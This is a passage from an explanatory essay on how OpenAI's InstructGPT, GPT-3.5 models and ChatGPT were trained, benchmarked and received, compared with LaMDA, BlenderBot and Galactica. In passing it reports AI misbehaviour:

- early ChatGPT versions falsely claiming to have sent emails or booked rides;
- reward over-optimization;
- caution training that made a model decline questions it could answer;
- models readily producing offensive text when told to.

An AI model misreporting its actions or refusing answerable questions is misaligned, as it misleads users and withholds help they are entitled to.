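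| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 |
| Summaries of news articles (overlap with a reference summary) | 18.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuAD (overlap with the right answer) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (overlap with the right answer) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
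| French to English (overlap with a reference translation) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. On these tests and on translation, all with worked examples in the prompts, the small InstructGPT scored about the same as the small GPT-3 or worse, and 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3.

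The small InstructGPT beats the large GPT-3 only in the first two rows, where a hundredfold increase in size hardly improves GPT-3. The large GPT-3 is therefore easy to beat on those tasks. The first row is also doubtful, because human raters found the small InstructGPT slightly less truthful and informative than the small GPT-3.

People preferred the responses of a small model trained to answer the question over those of a large model that often made no attempt to, even though the small model had less factual knowledge and weaker reading comprehension.

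### What fine-tuning cost

The next table shows the largest model's alignment tax on three tests, with and without worked examples in the prompt. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning included pretraining text, while the "RL only" version's did not.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RL only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
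| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone lowered benchmark scores the most, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them too. Adding pretraining text recovered much of the loss. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag (82 percent to 79), matched it on SQuAD, and came within about 3 points of it on the other two benchmarks.

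Without examples in the prompt, the decline on DROP was almost as large after the repair as before it. This may be partly due to the style of the answers. DROP's scoring compares the words of an answer with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. A few examples show the model what form of answer to give, and they raised InstructGPT's score from 15 to 33. Examples would not have helped so much if the model had lost the ability itself.

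Longer training brought back part of the drop in scores. When the researchers doubled the length of reinforcement learning for the smallest model, with pretraining text included, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Later studies have found similar losses in performance, but not in every case. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied the strength of the training on two base models. Moving from the weakest to the strongest setting lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57 to 55 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but from 82 to 66 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Both models improved on TruthfulQA. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training restored the safety of models that had learned to reason at length, but made their reasoning worse.

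By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models recalled structured knowledge, which requires working through a hierarchy to reach a fact, better than their base models did. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the trade-off between safety and capability the main unresolved challenge in this area.

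### Toxicity depended on the instruction

InstructGPT's results on toxic language were mixed. The researchers gave models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and a program scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

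When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and human raters found the same. When instructed to use offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The request for respect hardly changed GPT-3's output. Fine-tuning had made the model follow instructions more closely, whether they made its output more or less toxic, as one would expect from training that put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

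### Anthropic's test

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment with a more positive result, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. People chatted with the models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses. In separate conversations, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no supervised stage with written answers, trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and mixed no pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

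Fine-tuning made small models worse on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed about level when it also contained worked examples. Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus", and their answer to whether such training compromises abilities is "an almost-categorical no".

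The large RLHF models were ahead only on prompts without worked examples, which suggests that RLHF and the examples helped in much the same way. If RLHF had taught the models new facts or better reasoning, they should have been ahead with worked examples too.

The coding results are similar. The researchers applied ordinary RLHF, with almost no code in it, to models that had already had extra training on Python code. The 52-billion-parameter model improved on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. It improved even when allowed 100 attempts at each problem, so the training had not simply made it repeat its most likely answer. But the improvement was modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

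The evidence does not show that the alignment tax disappears in large models. In OpenAI's experiments without pretraining text, the largest model lost the most on SQuAD with worked examples, dropping 18 points, compared with 11 for the smallest model and 10 for the middle one. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used different tests, and Anthropic's did not include translation or finding answers in a passage, as SQuAD requires. Anthropic's small models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and the multiple-choice format of some tests favoured large models.

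### How much pretraining was it worth?

Davidson and colleagues later converted these published results into compute-equivalent gains, without running experiments of their own. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a model with 130 times the parameters took about 130 times the compute to train.

The survey found that, judging by contractors' preferences, the few-shot prompt improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Supervised fine-tuning then improved it more than a further 30-fold increase did, and RLHF more than another 130-fold increase. Multiplying the last two figures gives a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT's fine-tuning, the largest headline figure in the survey. Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. For example, having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem gave a gain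 of more than 26.

The 3,900 figure is a poor guide to how much more capable InstructGPT was. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which the training was meant to increase. It also extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest GPT-3 had only about 130 times the compute of the smallest in the comparison. And the largest GPT-3 was weak for its size because it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 230 for the smallest. Training it on more text would have improved it and reduced the estimated gain from fine-tuning.

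Davidson and colleagues found little or no gain for InstructGPT on most standard tests. They give a figure of more than 130 for three tests: TruthfulQA, summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts. TruthfulQA and the news summaries are the tasks on which size barely helped GPT-3. The Reddit result may not be a separate result, because the InstructGPT paper prints the same twelve scores for both sets of summaries, which looks like a copying error.

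Tests with checkable answers have since produced smaller, more meaningful numbers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the improvement from early reasoning models was roughly equivalent to that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

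Post-training is no longer always a small addition to pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2025), OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

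## What changed between GPT-3 in 2020 and the model behind ChatGPT in 2022?

ChatGPT almost certainly started from different pretrained weights than the GPT-3 of 2020, whereas InstructGPT started from the same weights as the GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues compared it with. When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 models on newer text than it had used for GPT-3 and on a great deal of computer code. Differences between ChatGPT and the 2020 GPT-3 therefore reflect both a new base model and new fine-tuning.

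### From davinci to ChatGPT

OpenAI sold access to its models under names such as davinci and text-davinci-002, and for most of 2022 it didn't explain how they were related. Around the time of ChatGPT's launch, it published a web page, since removed, called "Model index for researchers". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the index to draw a family tree of the main models. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022) supplies most of the dates and some of the earlier models.

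Davinci is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 2020. It was pretrained mostly on web pages, largely from 2016 to 2019, plus books and Wikipedia. It was not fine-tuned.

OpenAI then trained versions of GPT-3 further on code. Codex, which it described in July 2021, started as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and was trained on 159 gigabytes of code, compared with the 570 gigabytes of text used for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI sold access to a descendant of Codex as code-cushman-001.

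Separately, OpenAI fine-tuned davinci to follow instructions. Davinci-instruct-beta learned to imitate answers that people had written. Text-davinci-001 also learned from answers that other models had written and labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI calls this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It uses human ratings only to pick examples for the model to imitate, so it is supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF.

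Code-davinci-002 was available by the middle of 2022. OpenAI offered it for programming, but it was also the base model for the rest of the GPT-3.5 series. Its training data included ordinary language and billions of lines of public source code. A December 2022 news report, *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, cites OpenAI as saying that GPT-3.5 was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives a consistent knowledge cutoff, September 2021, for a later model in the series.

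OpenAI applied FeedME to code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002, and then used reinforcement learning against a reward model to make text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 was the first model in this sequence that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives its release date as November 28th, two days before ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT's fine-tuning followed the InstructGPT recipe, with conversations in place of single prompts. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with access to suggestions generated by a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT examples into dialogue and mixed them with the new conversations. To train the reward model, it took messages from trainers' chats with the bot, generated alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

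| Model | Released | Starting point | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | none | none |
| code-cushman-001 | after July 2021 | a 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 | further training on code |
| davinci-instruct-beta | before text-davinci-001 | davinci | supervised, on written answers |
| text-davinci-001 | by early 2022 | davinci | supervised (FeedME) |
| code-davinci-002 | by mid-2022 | undisclosed | probably none |
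| text-davinci-002 | by mid-2022 | code-davinci-002 | supervised (FeedME) |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | an unnamed GPT-3.5 model | supervised, on conversations, then RLHF |

Some of these links are uncertain. Ye and colleagues treat ChatGPT as a descendant of text-davinci-003, while Fu and colleagues think the two models descended separately from code-davinci-002. They also suspect that code-davinci-002 had some instruction tuning, although they call it the base model elsewhere in the essay.

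### A new base model

Ye and colleagues connect GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed line because OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain how their training differed. Fu and colleagues think it very unlikely that code-davinci-002 is simply davinci with code added. Its training data runs to 2021, two years later than davinci's. Davinci can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, while Fu and colleagues put code-davinci-002's limit at 8,192. GPT models learn separately what each position in the text means, so a model trained on 2,048 positions has learned nothing about later ones.

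The argument about length is good but not decisive, since OpenAI could have taught davinci the extra positions through long further training. This matters little for explaining ChatGPT, because either way OpenAI did a large amount of new pretraining between the two models, and none of it was RLHF.

The new base model may also have had a different architecture. Fu and colleagues mention that it could have been a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of a very large network, though they have no evidence that OpenAI used one. Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT used GPT-3's architecture, but nobody outside OpenAI can be as sure about ChatGPT's.

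An example from OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement shows why it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from fine-tuning or the base model. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. Better fine-tuning may explain the difference, since the trainers could have rewarded answers that challenge a false premise. But a better base model would also be more likely to connect the date with Columbus's death.

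### The same fine-tuning on two base models

Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 can be used to work around this problem roughly, because OpenAI made both with FeedME but from different base models. Comparing them with those base models shows how the old and new base each perform with and without the same kind of fine-tuning. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested all four models under the same conditions, along with text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT's model from March 2023.

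| Test (score in %) | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | old | old | new | new | new | new |
| Fine-tuning | none | FeedME | none | FeedME | RLHF | RLHF, chat |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.1 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 |
| BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks) | 39.1 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
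| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61.5 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 4.6 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs, no examples) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 2.5 | 33.1 | 10.7 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |

On school mathematics, the new base model, code-davinci-002, scores 48 points higher than the old one, davinci. The gap shrinks to 32 points when both are fine-tuned with FeedME, which raises the old model's score by 3.5 points and lowers the new one's by 13. Code-davinci-002 beats davinci on all 23 tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics, coding and truthfulness, and beats text-davinci-001 on all but DROP.

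The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF. Text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, scores higher on 20 of the 23 tests and nearly twice as high on HumanEval, where the prompt contains no examples. But it beats code-davinci-002, the base model from which both descend, on only 10 of the 23. Much of what RLHF added on these tests was performance that the base model already had and that supervised fine-tuning had reduced. The exceptions are programming and competition mathematics, where text-davinci-003 also scores well above the base model.

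Comparing these models is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI named the training method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 but not the data, which may have changed along with the base model. OpenAI may also have changed more than the algorithm between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

The testing method also exaggerates how weak davinci was. Zheng and colleagues required each model to write out its answer, which for a multiple-choice question means the right letter, and most prompts had only one worked example. Davinci scored 22.8 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options gives 25. Ouyang and colleagues had measured 79 percent for a GPT-3 of the same size. Davinci was bad at this test format, but it still knew how a passage might plausibly continue. The new base model had the same problem on DROP, where its score rose from 11 to 48 after fine-tuning.

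Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, davinci stopped giving usable answers on most of the datasets they tried. So the 35-point difference between the base models on MMLU is partly due to how well they follow the format. The difference on GSM8K is harder to explain that way, because the prompt contained eight worked solutions whose format the models could copy.

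Ye and colleagues' results are less favourable to RLHF than Zheng and colleagues'. Across 21 language-understanding datasets, text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. The difference most likely comes from the choice of tasks. A longer, better-organized answer can help with mathematics and programming, but it has little effect on labelling parts of speech or sentiment.

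### Stanford's comparison

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations, normally with five worked examples in the prompt. The models included davinci and text-davinci-002, but text-davinci-003 came out too late to be tested. Text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy on the main set of tasks. It scored 62.0 percent on TruthfulQA, and the next best model, from Anthropic, scored 36.2 percent.

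Liang and colleagues credited instruction tuning for text-davinci-002's lead on HELM. They had some reason to. Anthropic's model was also instruction-tuned, and it ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness despite being less than a tenth the size of a competing model from Microsoft and Nvidia. But text-davinci-002 also had a new base model of unknown size. HELM included no instruction-tuned davinci on the old base, so its results couldn't show how much of the lead came from tuning.

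HELM's results suggest that the gains in reasoning came from the base model rather than from instruction tuning, since the model without instruction tuning scored higher than the one with it. Code-davinci-002, the model without it, solved 52.1 percent of the GSM8K problems, and text-davinci-002 solved 35.0 percent. No other model, including davinci, scored above 16 percent. On artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, the two models scored 72.7 and 65.1 percent, and the best of the other text models scored 29.4 percent.

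### The text-davinci-002 mistake

For months in 2022, people outside OpenAI mistakenly believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. Writers on the forum LessWrong had noticed that the model tended to give nearly the same answer every time, even when a prompt allowed many. This fault is known as mode collapse. One of them published a long post about it and blamed RLHF in the title. By then the writer had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people, and none of them had questioned whether it was an RLHF model.

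The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT and sold text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. OpenAI did mention in a side note to the same announcement that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method, but few people seem to have noticed. After several well-placed people said that the method was not RLHF, the writer added a correction and removed RLHF from the title.

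OpenAI then confirmed in its model index that text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model. The index also made the name GPT-3.5 public, and outsiders learned that text-davinci-002 was no longer built on GPT-3. They had been wrong about both its fine-tuning and its base model.

Even with the correction, RLHF may have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. When a forum user asked which models had written the top-rated answers used in FeedME, Jan Leike replied that they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few base models among them. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their tendencies through training on their answers. Forum writers had also reported mode collapse in models that were actually trained with RLHF.

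It is hard to attribute a commercial model's behaviour to a training method because outsiders can observe only what the model writes. In this case, the model's repetitiveness could have come from RLHF, from plain imitation of good answers, from imitation of an RLHF model, or from some property of the new base model. Forum users suggested comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on the same prompts. One objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the models were trained on, and that researchers would do better to train their own models on known data, using different methods.

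A developer's explanation of its own model deserves more weight because the developer knows how it was made. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers' preference for longer answers and to over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues had measured the same bias towards length in a reward model two years earlier.

### Tracing each ability to its source

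The most detailed early attempt to explain ChatGPT from outside OpenAI is Fu and colleagues' essay of 11 December 2022, published eleven days after the chatbot's release. They credit pretraining with the ability to write text, factual knowledge, and learning from examples in the prompt, all of which davinci already had. They attribute the ability to follow instructions, including new kinds of instruction, to instruction tuning, and complex reasoning to training on code. They credit RLHF with longer and more balanced answers, the refusal of improper requests, and the ability to recognize questions beyond the model's knowledge.

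Fu and colleagues distinguish their claims by how sure they are. They call the claim about new kinds of instruction a conclusion, because at least four papers support it, and the claim about code a hypothesis. They call it an "educated guess", meaning they have no hard evidence, that GPT-3.5's base was larger than 175 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues guess that the later gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI sold at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price, was smaller than its predecessor.

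They also hold that fine-tuning unlocked abilities the model already had rather than adding new ones, which they call a very strong hypothesis. Their main reason is the small amount of fine-tuning data. OpenAI had given the same reason for InstructGPT, and it has the same weakness here. The benchmarks support a related claim in the essay, that on many tasks neither kind of fine-tuning could beat code-davinci-002.

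The claims about RLHF rest on much less evidence. ChatGPT was not yet available through OpenAI's API, so Fu and colleagues relied on what early users had noticed. They thought, for instance, that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt in exchange for keeping track of a conversation. Ye and colleagues tested this a few months later on gpt-3.5-turbo. Its accuracy at identifying opinions about particular features in laptop reviews rose from 86 percent with no examples to 91 percent with three. The two models before it gained less from the examples, about two points for text-davinci-003 and nothing for text-davinci-002.

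Fu and colleagues were most impressed that RLHF seemed to let ChatGPT distinguish what it knew from what it didn't. But OpenAI reported in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes claimed not to know an answer, then answered correctly when the user slightly rephrased the question. OpenAI also reported that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. If RLHF did teach the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, it did so unreliably.

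### Did code teach the model to reason?

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Davinci could hardly do it but code-davinci-002 could, and Fu and colleagues suspected that training on code was the main reason. Text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning but reasoned poorly, sometimes worse than the much smaller code-cushman-001. Google's PaLM, whose training data included a few percent of code, could reason step by step. Programs break tasks into steps and often refer back to something defined many lines earlier, so predicting code may teach a model to do both.

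Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and one of them became weaker after publication. They had written that text-davinci-001 couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning at all, but Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google, pointed out that it could, though much less well. So a model built on the old base already had the ability to some degree.

The jump in GSM8K scores from about 16 to 60 percent between text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 fits the hypothesis. It fits several others too, because the new base model also had newer text and may have been larger or trained for longer. Other rows in Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that skill at code and skill at reasoning can come apart:

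| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 53.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 56.4 | 12.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.2 | 24.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.2 | 53.9 |

Meta's LLaMA models solved about half as many programming problems as code-davinci-002 but came within 7 points of it in mathematics. Text-davinci-003 was more than twice as good as code-davinci-002 at programming but no better at mathematics. These results are evidence against the idea that a model's reasoning ability is proportional to its programming ability. They are weaker evidence about whether training on code improves reasoning, because a model might learn to reason from code without becoming a good programmer, and LLaMA's pretraining text also included some code.

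Fu and colleagues proposed comparing three models of 11 or 12 billion parameters: code-cushman-001, Google's T5, and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5. This would separate the effect of code from that of instruction tuning, but it would add a confound, because T5 has a different architecture and, as Liang and colleagues note, Google didn't design it to learn from examples in a prompt. A cleaner test would be to train two base models of the same design and size with the same compute, replacing part of the text with code in only one of them. OpenAI's models from 2020 to 2022 include no such pair, so code remains a plausible but unproven explanation for GPT-3.5's better reasoning.

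### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has never published the sizes of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 or the first ChatGPT model, and HELM lists the first two as unknown. OpenAI also has not published how much text and code it used to train GPT-3.5, in what proportions, or with how much compute. It has not said whether it trained the new base model from scratch, or whether the architecture differed from GPT-3's. The pretraining losses it released in 2026 give some evidence of how good its base models were, but not of which of these changes made them better.

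OpenAI also disclosed less about ChatGPT's fine-tuning than about InstructGPT's. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported the number of prompts at each step, the settings and the compute. For ChatGPT, OpenAI described the procedure but gave none of these numbers and didn't name the starting model. It also didn't publish a comparison between ChatGPT and its base model, and the InstructGPT results were informative because they included that comparison.

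## Why did ChatGPT spread when similar models were already on sale?

OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3.5 models, mostly to software developers, for months before it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT quickly reached a much wider public. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that more than a million people tried it within five days, a milestone that took Facebook ten months. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users by the end of January. According to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years.

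The UBS numbers are outside estimates that drew on web-traffic data from the firm Similarweb, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). But even half as many users would have been extraordinary growth, and OpenAI hadn't expected it. Altman said he would have guessed about a tenth of the hype.

### What the builders said

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, reports interviews with four people who worked on the chatbot. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the project and the first author of the PPO paper, said that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from earlier models in raw ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, but was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through the API, OpenAI's paid interface for programmers.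 Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a bit, so it "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Leike said the team didn't know why ChatGPT had gone viral.

The earlier models in these remarks are the GPT-3.5 models of 2022, not the GPT-3 of 2020, but no single model quite fits both Schulman's and Leike's statements. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the earlier model with scores closest to ChatGPT's was text-davinci-003, which had been on sale for only two days when ChatGPT was released. Customers had already had access for months to the base model, code-davinci-002, and a less capable assistant built on it.

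### From answering questions to holding a conversation

In a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman described how ChatGPT came about. He had worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of web searches. People usually have follow-up questions, and their questions sometimes need clarifying, so the team decided to make the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5 and soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. Web browsing came to matter less because the model already contained so much knowledge.

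Chat was not OpenAI's main effort. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the first versions fine-tuned to follow instructions were unreliable but so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while".

Schulman said dialogue data helped because it gave the model and the people labelling its answers a better-defined task. The earlier instruction models had learned to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which is vague, whereas most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. If that led labellers to make more consistent choices, the reward model would have had a clearer preference to learn. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no figures on how often ChatGPT's labellers agreed.

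Fine-tuning sometimes needed very little data to correct a fault. Early versions would produce false claims to have sent an email or called an Uber, which they couldn't do. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things mostly fixed the problem, even for actions the examples didn't cover. The model gained no new abilities, but users could now trust its descriptions of what it could do.

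Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, though not with one round of training on human-written answers. Someone could also have come fairly close, he said, by adding a chat window to the instruction model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released just before ChatGPT (evidently text-davinci-003). He said that model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

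### Chatbots and demos that did not catch on

ChatGPT's popularity could have come from fine-tuning on dialogue, a free web page that anyone could use, a format that lets users correct the model, or good timing. Several earlier systems had only some of these advantages.

| System | Available from | Fine-tuned on dialogue | Open to the public | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in the Playground | 2020 | no | paying customers | no |
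| LaMDA (Google) | August 2022 | yes | waiting list | three guided demos |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | yes | adults in the US | yes |
| Galactica (Meta) | November 2022 | no | yes, for three days | no |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | yes | yes, free | yes |

In the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, a customer typed some text and GPT-3 continued it. If the result was wrong, the customer rewrote the prompt and tried again. With ChatGPT, the user could just say what was wrong. In an example from OpenAI's launch announcement, a user pastes in faulty code and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks for more information, the user explains that an error never surfaces, and ChatGPT suggests that a channel in the program may never be closed. OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that the model usually guessed what users meant instead of asking as it did here.

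Such exchanges need a suitable model as well as a chat window. A base model can continue a transcript of a conversation, but it may not continue it helpfully. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compares the base and fine-tuned versions of a 137-billion-parameter Google model, also called LaMDA, that was pretrained on web text and public dialogue. Both versions were given the same start to a conversation, which in one test was a single greeting in which the model introduced itself as Mount Everest and in the other was a few turns of music recommendations. Crowdworkers then chatted with each version, and other crowdworkers rated the replies.

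| Role | Model | Helpful replies | Replies in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | base | 18% | 85% |
| Mount Everest | fine-tuned | 65% | 91% |
| Music recommender | base | 31% | 84% |
| Music recommender | fine-tuned | 57% | 89% |

The conversational format got the base model to play its role but didn't make it useful. When a user asked the model, which was playing a mountain, how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information. Fine-tuning doubled or tripled the share of helpful replies, but some of the gain must have come from search, because only the fine-tuned model could look things up and a reply had to be correct to count as helpful. LaMDA learned to rate its own candidate replies, and the system removed the unsafe ones and sent the best of the rest. This method of Google's wasn't RLHF either.

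Hardly anyone could use LaMDA, however. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reports that access began in August 2022 with small groups of Android users in the US, who could try three guided demos, one of them about dogs. When Google (2022) invited people in New Zealand to register interest that October, it stressed that the demos "aren't finished products". LaMDA could not have spread with access this limited, however good it was. Wider access might not have been enough. Schulman's impression from Google's paper was that LaMDA was good at playing characters but less suited to practical jobs such as reworking code.

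BlenderBot 3 is a harder case to explain. Meta put it on a public web page in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. It had 175 billion parameters, a chat window, internet search and a memory of earlier conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was fine-tuned on many dialogue datasets and on human feedback, without reinforcement learning. In one test, crowdworkers rated 64.8 percent of its replies as good, compared with 43.0 percent for its base model with worked examples in the prompt. On questions about recent news, raters found it about as truthful and interesting as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, more up to date and somewhat less sensible. Those questions suited BlenderBot 3 because it could search the web and text-davinci-002 couldn't.

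Even so, BlenderBot never became popular. Meta attracted its first users with a small advertising campaign, and Shuster and colleagues' early figures cover only about 9,200 messages from the largest version. The bot got bad press for replies that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*). It was also irritatingly cautious, changing the subject when a safety filter flagged a message.

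A free chat page and fine-tuning on dialogue were therefore not enough to make a chatbot spread. BlenderBot was open only to adults in the US, which limited its audience, but ChatGPT could also handle a wider range of tasks. Meta had trained BlenderBot largely on short social conversations and factual questions. Kahn reports that on ChatGPT's first day, people used it to debug code, write a recipe and draft a *Seinfeld* script. That range depended on both the base model and the kinds of request in the fine-tuning data.

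Galactica, Meta's language model for science, was capable and had a public demo, but it was not trained as a chat assistant. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 20.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Google's much larger PaLM scored 8.8 percent. Galactica also beat the latest GPT-3 at recalling equations, by 68.2 percent to 49.0. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta withdrew the demo after three days because of an outcry over scientific text that sounded right but was false. ChatGPT, which also made things up, launched two weeks later.

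Galactica's three days online were too few to show how many people would have used it, but they do show that a free page and good benchmark scores did not guarantee a good reception. Meta had also advertised Galactica as a tool that could summarize papers and write encyclopedia articles, where invented facts are a serious fault. OpenAI, by contrast, called ChatGPT a research preview and listed false answers first among its limitations.

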